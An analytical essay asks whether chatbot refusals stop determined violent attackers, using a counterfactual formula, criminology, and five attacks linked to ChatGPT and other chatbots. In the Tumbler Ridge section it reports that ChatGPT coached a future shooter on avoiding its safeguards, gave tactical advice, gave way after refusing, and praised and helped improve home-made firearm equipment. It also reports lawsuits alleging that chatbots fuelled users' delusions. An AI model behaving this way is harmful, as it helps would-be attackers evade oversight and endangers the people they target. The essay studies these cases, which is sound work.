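# Do chatbot refusals stop determined violent attackers?

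## Refusals, determined attackers and the argument that refusing changes nothing

A chatbot refuses when it declines to give some or all of the help a user asks for. Companies such as OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (maker of Claude) train their chatbots to refuse requests that could help someone hurt other people. Someone planning a shooting or a bombing can still try search engines, forums and other companies' chatbots after a refusal, so people disagree about how much harm refusals prevent. The answer affects how strict companies should make their chatbots and how much blame a company deserves when its chatbot has helped an attacker.

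On New Year's Day 2025, a man who had used ChatGPT in his planning blew up a truck outside a Las Vegas hotel. According to the magazine Mother Jones, an OpenAI spokesperson said afterwards that the chatbot had given "information already publicly available on the internet", along with warnings. That is not much of a defence unless a refusal would have been pointless or nearly so, which the spokesperson did not claim.

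### Refusals, bans, police referrals and warnings

A chatbot can refuse all or part of a request. OpenAI trained its older models either to comply or to refuse outright, depending on what the user seemed to intend. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, call that approach brittle when the user's purpose is unclear, and describe the training that replaced it in GPT-5. The newer model can give a full answer, a general answer that leaves out the operational detail (a "safe-completion"), or a courteous refusal with a short reason and some alternatives. During training, each reply gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product. A reply that plainly breaks the rules scores 0 for safety, so it gets no reward however helpful it is.

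Under the rule for crime and violence, the test is whether a reply would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The one exception is that if a user states a clear intent to harm, the model should decline to give even general information that it would give anyone else. Yuan and colleagues tested the method on about 9,000 prompts drawn from ChatGPT traffic. In the controlled comparison, replies to ambiguous requests became safer, while replies to openly malicious ones stayed about as safe as before. They measured only the model's replies, so their results don't show what users did next, which is the question in dispute here.

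An account ban takes away a user's access to the service, whereas a refusal leaves the user free to type another question. A police referral is a company's report to the police about a user it believes may be dangerous. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), OpenAI promises to revoke access when it finds someone using its tools to plan violence, and to notify the police when conversations point to an "imminent and credible" risk to others. Automated systems look for warning signs in what users write and do, and trained staff review what the systems flag. This process can lead to a ban or a report even if the chatbot answered the user's question, and a refusal does not necessarily lead to either.

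A company can also ban a user without alerting the police. OpenAI banned an account belonging to the person who later killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, and did not tell the police until after the attack. Plaintiffs now allege that the company's global affairs team overruled recommendations to alert the police, which OpenAI denies (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

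A chatbot can also try to turn the user away from violence. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave, includes an example in which a user announces a wish to shoot someone. The preferred reply suggests talking to a trusted person or a professional, and a bare "I can't help with that" counts as a minor fault. Discouragement and refusal often occur together, and some current research tries to join them more closely. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that keeps the refusal and adds an explanation and constructive alternatives. But a chatbot can also discourage violence without refusing to help. According to OpenAI, the Las Vegas attacker received both warnings and information in the same conversation.

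OpenAI has since replaced that version of the document. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises the guidance around five values, including harm minimization. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two texts line by line and, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), judged them similar in philosophy and practice, with the "red line" principles unchanged.

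### Comparing two courses of events

The counterfactual impact of a refusal is the difference between the harm that follows it and the harm that would have followed if the chatbot had helped. Only one of these outcomes happens for any given request, so calculating the difference requires estimating the other.

AI policy researchers have made this kind of comparison for some years under the name "marginal risk", mostly in arguments about open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision. Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging such models by the risk they add to what existing technology already allows. Their procedure, as *Sociotechnical Implications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Information Access* (2024) sets it out, has six steps:

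1. Name the threat.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without the open model.
3. Look at the defences that exist without it.
4. Gather evidence of added risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against that added risk.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues checked earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found many of the assessments incomplete. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) accepts that a model adds minimal risk if it only replicates what is already cheap and accessible, but notes that most evaluations still do not systematically measure models against such baselines.

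For a refusal, the comparison fits in one line. A refused attacker may find a substitute, go ahead without one, or give up. Then:

**Impact per refused attacker = Hc − (s × Hs + u × H0)**

- **Hc** is the expected harm if the chatbot helps. "Expected" means the average over everything that might happen, including the cases where the attacker loses heart or the police step in despite the help.
- **s** is the share of refused attackers who find a substitute source, and **Hs** is the expected harm from those people.
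- **u** is the share who go ahead with no such help from anywhere, and **H0** is the expected harm from them.
- **g** is the share who give up. The three shares sum to 1, and g has no term of its own in the formula because someone who gives up does no harm.

Because the shares sum to 1, the same quantity can be written as s × (Hc − Hs) + u × (Hc − H0) + g × Hc. This version separates three ways a refusal can prevent harm. Attackers who use a substitute may do less harm than they would with the chatbot, those who go without may do even less, and some may give up. Giving up removes the whole of Hc, so one attacker in ten giving up prevents as much harm as making everyone's substitute a tenth less useful.

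Reading the three parts separately assumes that all three groups would have been equally dangerous with the chatbot's help. That is doubtful, because the people who find a substitute are probably more capable than the people who don't. If so, they account for more than their share of the harm.

The result can also be negative, because a refusal could in principle send someone from a chatbot with warnings and human reviewers to a source with neither. The value of s also depends on what other companies do. Most refused attackers may quickly find a substitute if only one company refuses, and fewer will if all of them do, though nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

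Counterfactual impact is easy to confuse with the legal idea of a but-for cause, something without which the outcome would not have occurred. The but-for test gives only a yes or a no. In *Incident 886*, the Las Vegas entry in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, the editors apply that test and doubt that ChatGPT passes it, because its role seemed secondary and the information was reportedly general and available elsewhere. They may well be right about that case. But a chatbot can fail the but-for test and still have made an attack worse, and the formula would include that added harm.

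The formula covers only attackers. Most people who ask a chatbot about weapons or poisons are not planning to hurt anyone, and the harm of refusing them should be counted separately. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Claude should behave, addresses this by having Claude imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and ask which reply would be best across all of them. It also lists eight considerations for weighing a potential harm. One is counterfactual impact, and the example given is freely available information.

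### The substitution argument

Substitution means replacing a blocked source, method or target with another. The substitution argument is that refusals prevent no harm, because determined attackers get equal help elsewhere. It needs four premises, each of which specifies part of the formula.

| Premise | What it assumes in the formula | Sections that test it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A refused attacker keeps going. | g = 0 | What terrorists and criminals do when one method is blocked; What happens when a lethal means becomes harder to reach |
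| 2. Switching costs too little to matter. | s = 1 and u = 0, with nothing lost on the way | What happens when a lethal means becomes harder to reach; Blocked searches and closed platforms |
| 3. The substitute is as useful. | Hs = Hc | Whether search engines and forums can replace a chatbot; Whether another chatbot will answer |
| 4. A refusal does nothing except withhold information. | No other effect on the shares or on the harm | Discouragement, detection and reports to the police |

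Substituting the first three into the formula gives an impact of Hc − Hc, which is zero. The fourth excludes effects unrelated to information, such as a user having second thoughts, that could change this result.

Much of the evidence on whether people keep going after being blocked comes from outside AI. Criminologists use "displacement" to mean that blocked crime moves to another place, time, target or method. The opposite is "diffusion of benefits", when a preventive measure also reduces crime it was not aimed at. Public health researchers study means restriction, or making lethal methods harder to get in order to reduce deaths.

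The argument that refusing changes nothing assumes that an attacker loses almost nothing by switching to another source. This is a stronger assumption than it sounds, because switching takes time and effort, and the attacker may make mistakes with the new source or risk exposure while looking for it. OpenAI's 2025 *Model Spec* describes a case where the user really would lose almost nothing. It lets the model translate or reformat most kinds of restricted text that the user has pasted in, because a user who already has the content gains very little. That reasoning seems sound, but it doesn't extend to everything that is publicly available, because an attacker still has to find the right fact among wrong answers, and a beginner may not understand it in the form in which it appears.

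How much a refusal changes depends on the chatbot's uplift, meaning how much better a person performs a task with it than with the best other sources available. The third premise of the argument that refusing changes nothing is that uplift is zero. Andrea Ringrose, a threat assessment practitioner in Vancouver, told Mother Jones that chatbots let vulnerable people put together, within minutes, plans they could not have assembled alone. Ringrose works with such cases, which gives this account some weight, but nobody tested it by comparing these people with similar people who attempted the same thing using ordinary searches, which would settle the question.

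As for the fourth premise, the companies' own documents treat a refusal as more than withholding information. Under the 2025 *Model Spec*, a model should refuse a user who reveals an illicit purpose, even if it would give the same information in another context, because helping would implicitly endorse that purpose. If endorsement has any effect on a person who is working up to violence, then a chatbot's help gives an attacker more than information. A threat assessment specialist with psychiatric expertise described something like this to Mother Jones, based on about half a dozen recent cases in which insecure people felt powerful when they got technical answers. So few cases, all confidential, are thin evidence, but a page of search results would probably not have the same effect.

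A person can accept the whole substitution argument and still want chatbots to refuse. Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should hesitate to give step-by-step instructions for something dangerous even if the user could find them elsewhere, because giving them without hesitation would not fit Claude's character. This reason concerns what kind of agent Claude should be, not how many people get hurt, so it doesn't depend on whether the substitution argument is right.

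### The argument that information was never the obstacle

A second argument also implies that refusals have zero impact, and people often confuse it with the first. On this view, attackers do not need a substitute because a lack of information was never what held them back. Most of them lack something else, perhaps a weapon, an opportunity or the nerve. In the formula, Hc, Hs and H0 are then all equal, so the impact is zero for any shares s and u, as long as nobody gives up.

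Direct evidence that refusals make no difference to violent attackers is hard to find. The closest comes from OpenAI's reports on the misuse of its models. Nimmo (2025), in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, finds that hostile users add AI to "old playbooks" to move faster, and do not gain new offensive capability from it. But those users were running scams, cyberattacks and covert influence campaigns, and already had a playbook. A nineteen-year-old contemplating a first and only attack has no earlier operation to speed up, and may have nobody else to ask for help.

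The two arguments need different tests. A test of the substitution argument compares people who have a chatbot with people who have the next best source, while a test of whether information was the obstacle compares people who have help with people who have none. A study in which people did as well with search engines as with chatbots would support the substitution argument, but it would not show whether information was the obstacle.

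The two arguments are also in tension. The more trouble refused attackers take to find the information elsewhere, the more plausible the substitution argument looks, and the harder it is to maintain that they had no use for the information. Attackers may still want information they don't need, and some of what they ask for may be reassurance. But both arguments fail if refusals make some people stop.

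### Who counts as determined

Nearly everything above turns on the word "determined", which gets slippery once it meets particular people.

If a refusal could not have stopped the Las Vegas attacker, a decorated Green Beret, the reason may have little to do with his determination. A soldier's training may already cover much of what he would ask a chatbot, which would put H0 close to Hc. An equally determined person with no training could be in a very different position, so determination should not be confused with skill.

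A potential attacker's determination can change over time, so a refusal could matter in one week and not in another. Suicidality is a core factor in many mass shootings, according to Mother Jones, and a suicidal teenager might be set on an attack one week and half ready to abandon it the next. Preparation can last long enough for such changes. A boy in Finland who stabbed three girls at his school had made hundreds of ChatGPT queries over nearly four months beforehand, though whether he ever wavered is not reported in the published accounts. Wavering is also easy to miss after an attack, because the whole period then looks like the carrying out of a single plan.

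An organised cell can divide up the work and try several sources at once. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, from February 2026, reports that the operators it tracks seldom keep to one platform and sometimes use several AI models at different stages. Those operators ran influence operations and the like, but a violent cell could presumably do the same, so s is probably high. It is less clear whether the determined party is the cell or its individual members, since a member can quit after the cell has committed itself and the cell can go on without them.

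If "determined attacker" means someone who will succeed whatever happens, the claim that refusals do not stop determined attackers is true only by definition. Anyone who gave up after a refusal would not count as determined, so no evidence could count against the claim. It would be equally true of locked doors and armed guards. It also has no practical use, because a company deciding how to answer a message cannot tell which senders fit the definition. The main question, how many would-be attackers fit it, remains open.

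A usable definition has to work before the attack and must not mention its outcome. From here on, a determined attacker is a person who intends serious violence and keeps pursuing it after meeting an obstacle. Evidence of both parts has to come from what the person has already done. Intent may show in leakage, which is an attacker's disclosure of violent intent to others before the attack. Persistence shows when someone keeps preparing after an obstacle such as a failed purchase or a visit from the police. The refusal under study cannot count as the obstacle, because that would make the definition circular again.

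Under this definition, whether determined attackers get past the next obstacle is an open factual question, and some of them will not. The definition also leaves many people unclassified. Someone whose first obstacle is a chatbot's refusal has no record of persistence yet, and a company that sees only the conversation may not know about the record of someone who does. Even the Tumbler Ridge attacker is hard to classify. A second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI says it found only after the attack, could be a sign of persistence after the ban, but how the attacker used it remains unclear.

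## Attacks in which the attacker used a chatbot

At least five attacks between January 2025 and February 2026 have a publicly reported link to a chatbot. If the substitution argument is right, an attacker who met a refusal should have turned to another source and lost little by doing so. To test this, we need to know what help each attacker wanted, whether the chatbot refused, and what the attacker did next. We also need to know what skills, weapons and other sources the attacker already had, because a chatbot's help can't make much difference to someone who already has everything the attack requires.

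Few outsiders have read the conversations, and the quality of the evidence varies a lot from case to case.

| Attack | Harm to others | Where the account of the chats comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Truck explosion, Las Vegas, January 1, 2025 | 7 injured | Logs that the police released |
| Shooting, Florida State University, April 2025 | 2 killed, 6 injured | Logs from a state's attorney's office |
| Clinic bombing, Palm Springs, California, May 17, 2025 | 1 death in all, 4 injured | Federal investigators |
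| School stabbing, Pirkkala, Finland, May 2025 | 3 injured | Court documents |
| Shootings, Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, February 10, 2026 | 8 killed, about two dozen injured | A magazine's review of the logs, which a judge has since ordered released in part |

The car explosion near the Red Fort in Delhi on November 10, 2025, may be a sixth case. That depends on whether Indian investigators can show that the people behind it used a chatbot. Nothing below relies on this case.

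### Las Vegas and the but-for test

The Las Vegas attacker used ChatGPT through the morning and early afternoon of December 27, 2024, five days before the explosion, according to the AI Incident Database, which cites the police logs. He asked about explosives, ammunition and the relevant regulations, and Mother Jones reports that he also sought advice on evading surveillance. ChatGPT answered and, according to OpenAI, included warnings. Neither the database nor Mother Jones describes a refusal, so we can't tell from this case what he would have done if ChatGPT had refused.

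About a week after the explosion, the Las Vegas police announced that the attacker had used generative AI, including ChatGPT, to help plan the attack. OpenAI replied that the information ChatGPT gave him was already public. Both statements can be true, since he could have used ChatGPT without needing it. The disagreement is over what would have happened without ChatGPT, which neither statement establishes.

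The Incident Database lists the Las Vegas attack, although its editors doubted that the case met their but-for standard. That standard requires an AI system to have played an important role in the chain of events, "such that the specific harm would not have occurred without the system's involvement". The editors included the case because it was one of the first prominent attacks with a reported link to generative AI. A listing in the database therefore doesn't mean the editors found that the chatbot caused the harm.

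Whether ChatGPT was a but-for cause of the "specific" harm depends on how narrowly that harm is defined. A trained soldier would very likely have caused an explosion outside that hotel without ChatGPT. But if the harm is that particular explosion, with its seven injuries, ChatGPT was a but-for cause if its answers led to even a small change in the device or the plan. It isn't possible to tell from the logs whether they did, because the logs don't show what he already knew or looked up elsewhere.

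The but-for test also fails when an outcome has more than one sufficient cause, a well-known problem that philosophers and lawyers call overdetermination. Suppose an attacker could have got the same instructions from a chatbot or a website. Whichever one he used was not a but-for cause, because he could have used the other. OpenAI's remark about public information follows the same reasoning. It may accurately describe what one company's refusal would have achieved. But if the same reasoning is applied to every source, none of them counts as a cause, even though the attacker could not have got the instructions if all of them had withheld them.

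The editors' doubts seem well founded in the Las Vegas case. The attacker had trained as a soldier, and the reported chats took up part of one day. A refusal would probably have delayed him by an afternoon of searching.

### A last-minute question at Florida State University

The man accused of the Florida State University shooting already had his gun when he asked ChatGPT a basic question about operating it. WCTV, a television station in Tallahassee, obtained the chat logs and compared them with the police timeline. According to Mother Jones's account of the station's analysis, the chatbot answered and offered to tailor its reply further, and the first victim was shot less than three minutes later. In earlier conversations, the accused had written about suicidal thoughts and asked about activity at the student union and what happens to school shooters in the courts.

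These accounts mention no refusal either. The answer would have been very easy to find elsewhere, since gun owners often ask such questions and manufacturers print the answers in their manuals. But the attacker asked very late. A person with months to prepare can easily get around a refusal, while someone standing near a crowd with a gun he can't operate has to work it out by hand, search on a phone, or leave.

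He would most likely have worked it out. A refusal at that point would plausibly have caused a short delay, with a small chance of a larger effect if the delay gave him time to reconsider or gave someone else time to notice him, but this is a guess. The case does show that the time it takes to find publicly available information can matter much more in the middle of an attack than when planning at home.

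A chatbot that judged each message separately would also have had little reason to refuse the question, because nearly everyone who asks it has an innocent purpose. The grounds for suspicion were in this user's earlier messages. OpenAI says that after learning of the shooting in late April 2025, it found an account it believed to be his and passed the information to the police.

### Palm Springs and Pirkkala

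According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1104*, the Palm Springs bomber and a man in Washington State allegedly used a chatbot to research explosives and make their mixture more effective, and records show that the chatbot answered. The entry doesn't name the chatbot. Federal prosecutors accused the Washington man of paying for and shipping large quantities of an explosive precursor to the bomber.

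Obtaining materials was probably the harder obstacle, and the bomber had a willing supplier whom he could also consult instead of the chatbot. A refusal is therefore unlikely to have prevented the bombing, but it could have made the bomb weaker, since the questions were partly about effectiveness. The database's editors refer readers of this entry to their doubts about Las Vegas. An explosives examiner could learn more than the but-for test shows by comparing the chatbot's advice with what the two men built and what they had planned before they asked.

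In Pirkkala, the boy sent ChatGPT hundreds of queries over nearly four months about methods of attack, hiding evidence and past mass killings, according to a CNN report that Mother Jones summarises. OpenAI has not commented publicly on the case. The reported details do not show whether ChatGPT refused any of the queries.

The attacker could easily get a weapon, because almost any home has a knife, and had less to learn than a bomber would. This seems to support the view that lack of information was never what held the attacker back, but four months is a long time to keep asking for information one doesn't need. Perhaps the conversations helped sustain the plan, or perhaps they were a symptom of a preoccupation that web searches would have fed just as well. The number of queries is consistent with both explanations.

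The number of queries also matters, because a chatbot that refuses consistently for four months is a different obstacle from one that refuses once. An estimate of the effect of one refusal is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a few hundred on the same person. If each refusal had an independent 0.5% chance of making someone stop, 200 refusals would give about a 63% chance that at least one worked (1 − 0.995²⁰⁰). The refusals would not be independent, since a person who has ignored fifty will probably ignore the next, so the true figure would be lower.

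### Tumbler Ridge

The accounts discussed here describe outright refusals in only one of the five attacks, Tumbler Ridge. It is also the only one in which the company had already banned the attacker.

OpenAI's automated systems flagged the shooter's account in June 2025. According to Mother Jones, some staff debated telling the police, and company leaders decided the case did not meet OpenAI's threshold of "credible and imminent" risk. OpenAI banned the account. Eight months later the shooter, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, then five students and an educator at the local secondary school, and then herself.

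The Tumbler Ridge shooter had opened a second ChatGPT account after OpenAI banned her first. CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed this two weeks after the attack and said it had found the account only after the police named her. She had got past the company's systems for keeping banned users from opening new accounts, and the public learned little more for months.

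On September 24, 2026, Mother Jones published the first public description of what both accounts contained. *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats* (The Canadian Press, 2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. The magazine's reporter, Mark Follman, said in an interview that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history and spoken to several people with knowledge of the matter. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions about the reporting.

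So readers have had to trust the magazine's selection. There is some reason to think the excerpts are genuine. In December, the federal judge hearing the lawsuits wrote that many of the communications were already publicly known through media coverage, and she would have had little reason to write that if the published chats had been invented. But the excerpts may not be representative of all the conversations in the two accounts.

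According to the September report, OpenAI closed the first account after the shooter asked for advice about mass-killing scenarios set in a real place. On the second account, she told ChatGPT what had happened to the first. The chatbot explained why OpenAI had flagged her messages, advised her on avoiding its safeguards, and later gave her tactical advice. Follman said it sometimes pushed back or refused, but complied when she tried again. The accounts also contained discussions of firearms and explosives, long violent fantasies, and talk of becoming notorious. Her last exchanges, on the day of the attack, were about the timing of school shootings.

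Mother Jones published another article in November, based on several unnamed sources. It reported that ChatGPT praised a piece of firearm equipment the shooter had made at home and later advised her on improving it, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

### What she did after the refusals and the ban

If this account is accurate, the shooter did not give up when the chatbot refused her, so at least one attacker fits the premise that refused attackers keep going. But the case is much weaker evidence on the rest of the substitution argument than it seems. In the exchanges Follman describes, the same chatbot gave her what she wanted a little later, so she didn't need to look elsewhere.

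In the formula's terms, the substitute for a refused answer was the same product, so **Hs** was about equal to **Hc** and switching took almost no effort. A refusal like that has almost no impact, regardless of what search engines can do. The failure reflects the weakness of this particular safeguard and doesn't show that firm refusals are useless.

We can learn a bit more from the ban, since it was a firmer obstacle than a refusal. She had to open a new account, and she did. A threat assessment specialist with decades of experience told Mother Jones that this is common on digital platforms, where "subjects work around an account ban and keep going". The specialist described another recent case in which a perpetrator got around a ban, used a chatbot to produce threatening material quickly, and sent it to victims from at least ten email accounts. The published description of that case mentions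 no physical attack, but the persistence is similar.

The shooter returned to ChatGPT after she was banned. A Canadian law enforcement source had a different concern, complaining to Mother Jones that the ban merely sent a dangerous person to "some alternative chatbot", which the substitution argument also implies would happen. She may have preferred ChatGPT to the alternatives, perhaps because she was used to it, in which case they were not equal substitutes for her. Or signing up again may have been the easiest thing to do. She may also have used other chatbots or searches alongside it. Estimates of what a ban that held would have achieved differ greatly depending on which of these possibilities are true, and the published excerpts do not show which are.

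She is easier to classify as a determined attacker now than when only the ban was public. She kept seeking violent material after meeting an obstacle, and if the November article is right, she was also making equipment. It is less clear when her fantasies became an intention, since someone can write about killings for months without deciding to carry one out.

### Whether the help mattered at Tumbler Ridge

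The shooter had access to guns. The New York Times (2026) reports that she took two on the day of the attack. The police had confiscated guns from the family home and returned them, though authorities say she did not use those guns. According to Mother Jones, she had a history of involuntary hospitalisation and viewed a lot of violent and extremist material online, so ChatGPT was not her only source of ideas.

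She therefore probably already knew enough to attack a school, since a gunman can kill unarmed children at close range without expert advice. If the chatbot made things worse, it more plausibly did so by increasing the harm than by affecting whether the attack took place. Its advice on home-made equipment could have mattered if she used that equipment in the attack, and its tactical advice could have affected her choices on the day.

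The chatbot's reported compliments and its continued elaboration on mass killings could have strengthened her resolve even if every fact it gave her was useless, but no experiment can test this in her case. A practitioner who spoke to Mother Jones warned that individual cases do not prove that the technology alone can cause violence, because a shooter's motives usually have many sources. That warning applies with some force here, given her history.

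On December 3, 2026, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered that the chat logs be released on December 8 with narrow redactions. She held back the conversations about weapons and explosives, and gave the two sides 14 days to discuss a proposal for filing those under seal. This is a sensible precaution, though it means the public will be able to read the refusals and the fantasies but not most of the technical advice. Finding out whether the attacker could have got equal help elsewhere would require comparing that advice with what a search engine returns, which experts with access to the sealed material could do.

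Even complete chat logs would show only part of her preparation. The Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) told The Canadian Press that they had sought information from social media and other digital platforms, and that every company they asked had complied. A combined timeline of her searches and chats would be much more informative than the chats alone, especially if it showed what she did in the hour after each refusal. British Columbia's chief coroner has also announced an inquest, according to news coverage collected in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1375*. The inquest is meant to examine systemic and procedural problems, so it may or may not cover what she did after the refusals.

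### What the lawsuits claim about causes

Seven families of Tumbler Ridge victims sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in April 2026. Thirty people who were present at the shooting sued on September 2, and the province of British Columbia sued on September 21. Before the September suits, Bond counted more than 30 other cases against AI companies over suicides, mass shootings and other harms to or by chatbot users. Most of the plaintiffs' claims about the effect of ChatGPT have not been tested at trial, and the plaintiffs give several different explanations of what caused the harm.

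The most prominent claim, made by the survivors, is that OpenAI should have notified the police when it closed the account. Plaintiffs say that a warning could have prevented the attack. British Columbia's suit is also about the failure to report, according to AFP's *British Columbia sues OpenAI in US court over Canada school shooting* (2026). A report would have prevented the attack only if the RCMP had taken it seriously, found grounds to act, and acted in a way that still had an effect eight months later.

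Mother Jones said it was hard to know whether a report from OpenAI to the police would have worked. The police had gone to the shooter's home in 2023 after she started a fire, so the report would have been one more warning sign among several, but it would have differed from the others because it concerned violence against other people. A police officer who already knew the family might have read it very differently from an OpenAI employee who had only the chats.

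This dispute is about how OpenAI acted on what it knew. The plaintiffs could make the same complaint even if ChatGPT had refused every request, and a verdict for them would not show whether refusals prevent attacks. The AI Incident Database likewise lists Tumbler Ridge for the reported flagging and escalation process, whereas its Las Vegas entry is about the chatbot's answers.

Other claims do concern the chatbot's answers. The April plaintiffs accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooting. In American civil law, that usually depends on whether the defendant knowingly gave substantial assistance, which is a looser test than whether the attack would have failed without it. A getaway driver, for example, is still an accomplice if the robber could have escaped another way. So OpenAI could be right that an attacker had other sources and still face this claim, although the plaintiffs would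 have to prove what the company knew.

In Claims Journal's *OpenAI Faces New Lawsuits Linked to Shooting at Canadian School* (2026), Jay Edelson, the plaintiffs' lead lawyer, contrasts the case with someone typing a question about buying a gun into Google, and calls ChatGPT "technology where the chatbot is helping plan murders". He is claiming that the next best source would have been less useful to the attacker. Edelson is an advocate and offered no comparison to support this claim, but one is possible in principle.

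The plaintiffs also allege that ChatGPT induced the shooter to attack, according to The Guardian (2026). An earlier lawsuit made a similar claim about a man in Connecticut who killed his 83-year-old mother and himself in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had fuelled his paranoid beliefs about her. The substitution argument doesn't address such claims, because it applies only to people who already want to attack and are looking for help. If a chatbot helped create the wish to attack, the person wasn't already looking for help that they could have found elsewhere. Inducement is harder to prove than to allege, however, and ordinary refusals may not be the remedy, since the user may never ask for anything that sounds like help with violence.

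OpenAI has mostly answered on other grounds. It denies the allegation that its global affairs team overruled a recommendation to alert the police. In September it filed dozens of motions to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge suits, arguing that they belong in British Columbia. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, quotes a motion in which OpenAI states that the shooting involves local policing, mental health treatment, firearms regulation and schools. OpenAI made this point to argue about where to hold the trial, but it may well return to it if a court ever takes up causation, because these other institutions might have prevented the attack.

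DW reports that Altman has apologised to the town for not alerting the police, and that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Apologising does not amount to admitting that a call would have prevented the shooting. OpenAI has also said that it would report the first account under its current rules.

In Florida, OpenAI's defence deals more directly with the facts of the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes a motion to dismiss a woman's suit over the Florida State University shooting. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the shooter planned, and that it had no duty to warn in a way that could have prevented the shooting. A student whom the gunman shot has also filed a federal suit, alleging that ChatGPT helped plan the attack and seeking punitive damages (Sutton, 2026, *FSU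 shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Florida's own suit, from June 2026, instead accuses OpenAI of failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous. The state's attorney general is also conducting a criminal investigation into OpenAI over the shooting.

As reported, none of these defences relies on the claim that the attacker could have found equal help elsewhere. OpenAI made a similar claim to journalists after the Las Vegas attack. In court it has easier arguments to try first, such as those about location, knowledge and duty, and a judge who accepted one of them might never have to decide what a refusal would have changed.

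Corley ruled in December that OpenAI mostly did not have good enough reasons to keep the logs secret. She described ChatGPT's responses to a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health problems as "a central issue in these cases", but she did not decide that issue. In a separate dispute over access, the province's attorney general had said in September that OpenAI had refused to share the chat history with the provincial government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*).

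### People who were refused and gave up

Every case above begins with an attack. Someone who asked a chatbot for help, was refused and gave up would not appear among them, because the police would have nothing to investigate and newspapers would have nothing to report. This selection problem affects the number that matters most, the share **g** of refused attackers who give up.

Suppose that chatbots refuse 100 would-be attackers in a year, and that 60 give up and 40 attack anyway. Investigators would find 40 attacks that a refusal failed to prevent. They would find the same if chatbots refused only 40 would-be attackers and all of them attacked. Refusals would have prevented 60 attacks in the first scenario and none in the second, so no number of cases like Tumbler Ridge can show that **g** is zero.

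The threat assessment specialist who often sees people work around bans has a similarly skewed sample, because people who lose interest after a ban mostly don't end up in a threat assessor's files unless they alarm somebody in another way.

There is also a bias in the opposite direction. If a chatbot refused an attacker and he then learned what he needed from a website, the public record might show an ordinary attack with no AI connection. The refusal would be a minor detail in his search history, and investigators might not notice it. A chatbot that helped a killer is a much bigger story. The known cases therefore probably include too few attackers who switched to another source after a refusal, and they include none who gave up after one. This makes it risky to draw conclusions from the lack of a well-documented switch in the five cases above.

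Attacks that were never carried out occasionally become public. A wrongful death suit filed in March 2026 by the family of a Florida man who died by suicide alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot had sent him on delusional missions, and that he was armed and close to carrying out a mass-casualty attack near Miami's airport. Google responded that its safeguards generally perform well but that AI models are not perfect. The case did not involve a refusal, but it shows that an abandoned attack may become public only after a death and a lawsuit.

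Nobody outside the AI companies knows how many chatbot queries have come from people planning violence, either, or how many of those were refused. ChatGPT alone handled more than 2.5 billion queries a day by OpenAI's count. Mother Jones reported in the spring of 2026 that only a few attacks by people using chatbots had occurred, but that threat assessment professionals were seeing a growing number of dangerous cases that were confidential. Those cases involved several companies' chatbots, and most of the half-dozen that one specialist described concerned possible workplace violence. OpenAI and its competitors ordinarily cannot see what users write under many corporate plans.

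The companies could reduce some of this uncertainty. OpenAI can see how often users try again after a refusal, and how often banned users come back and get caught. But it can't tell whether a user who stops typing has given up on an attack or moved to a search engine. The police can see the searches and purchases of people who went on to attack or came close. Linking the two sets of records would mean tracking refused users into police files, which would seriously invade the privacy of people who mostly never meant any harm. A more modest approach would be for threat assessment teams to ask people they reach before an attack what they did after a chatbot refused them. Those people aren't a random sample either, but some of them will have stopped, unlike the five attackers above.

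## What terrorists and criminals do when one method is blocked

Police files on completed attacks can't show how many attackers gave up after a chatbot refused them. Researchers who study hijacking and ordinary crime can better estimate how many people give up, because they can count offences before and after a method is blocked. The total number of offences should stay about the same if everyone switches to another method, and fall if some people give up.

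### Kinds of displacement and the choice behind them

Criminologists sort displacement by what the offender changes. Fennelly and Perry, in *Situational Crime Displacement*, list place, time, target, offence and tactic. If a car park hires a guard, a car thief might go to another car park (place), wait until the guard goes home (time), pick a different kind of car (target), burgle houses instead (offence), or steal keys rather than force locks (tactic). Terrorism researchers mostly study changes of target and tactic, which they usually call substitution or transference.

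Most of them explain these changes with a rational-choice model, in which offenders weigh what they expect to gain against what they expect to lose. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, write the condition for a crime as:

**p × B > (1 − p) × C**

Here p is the offender's estimate of the chance of success, B is the benefit of succeeding and C is the loss from failing. Security measures lower p or raise C.

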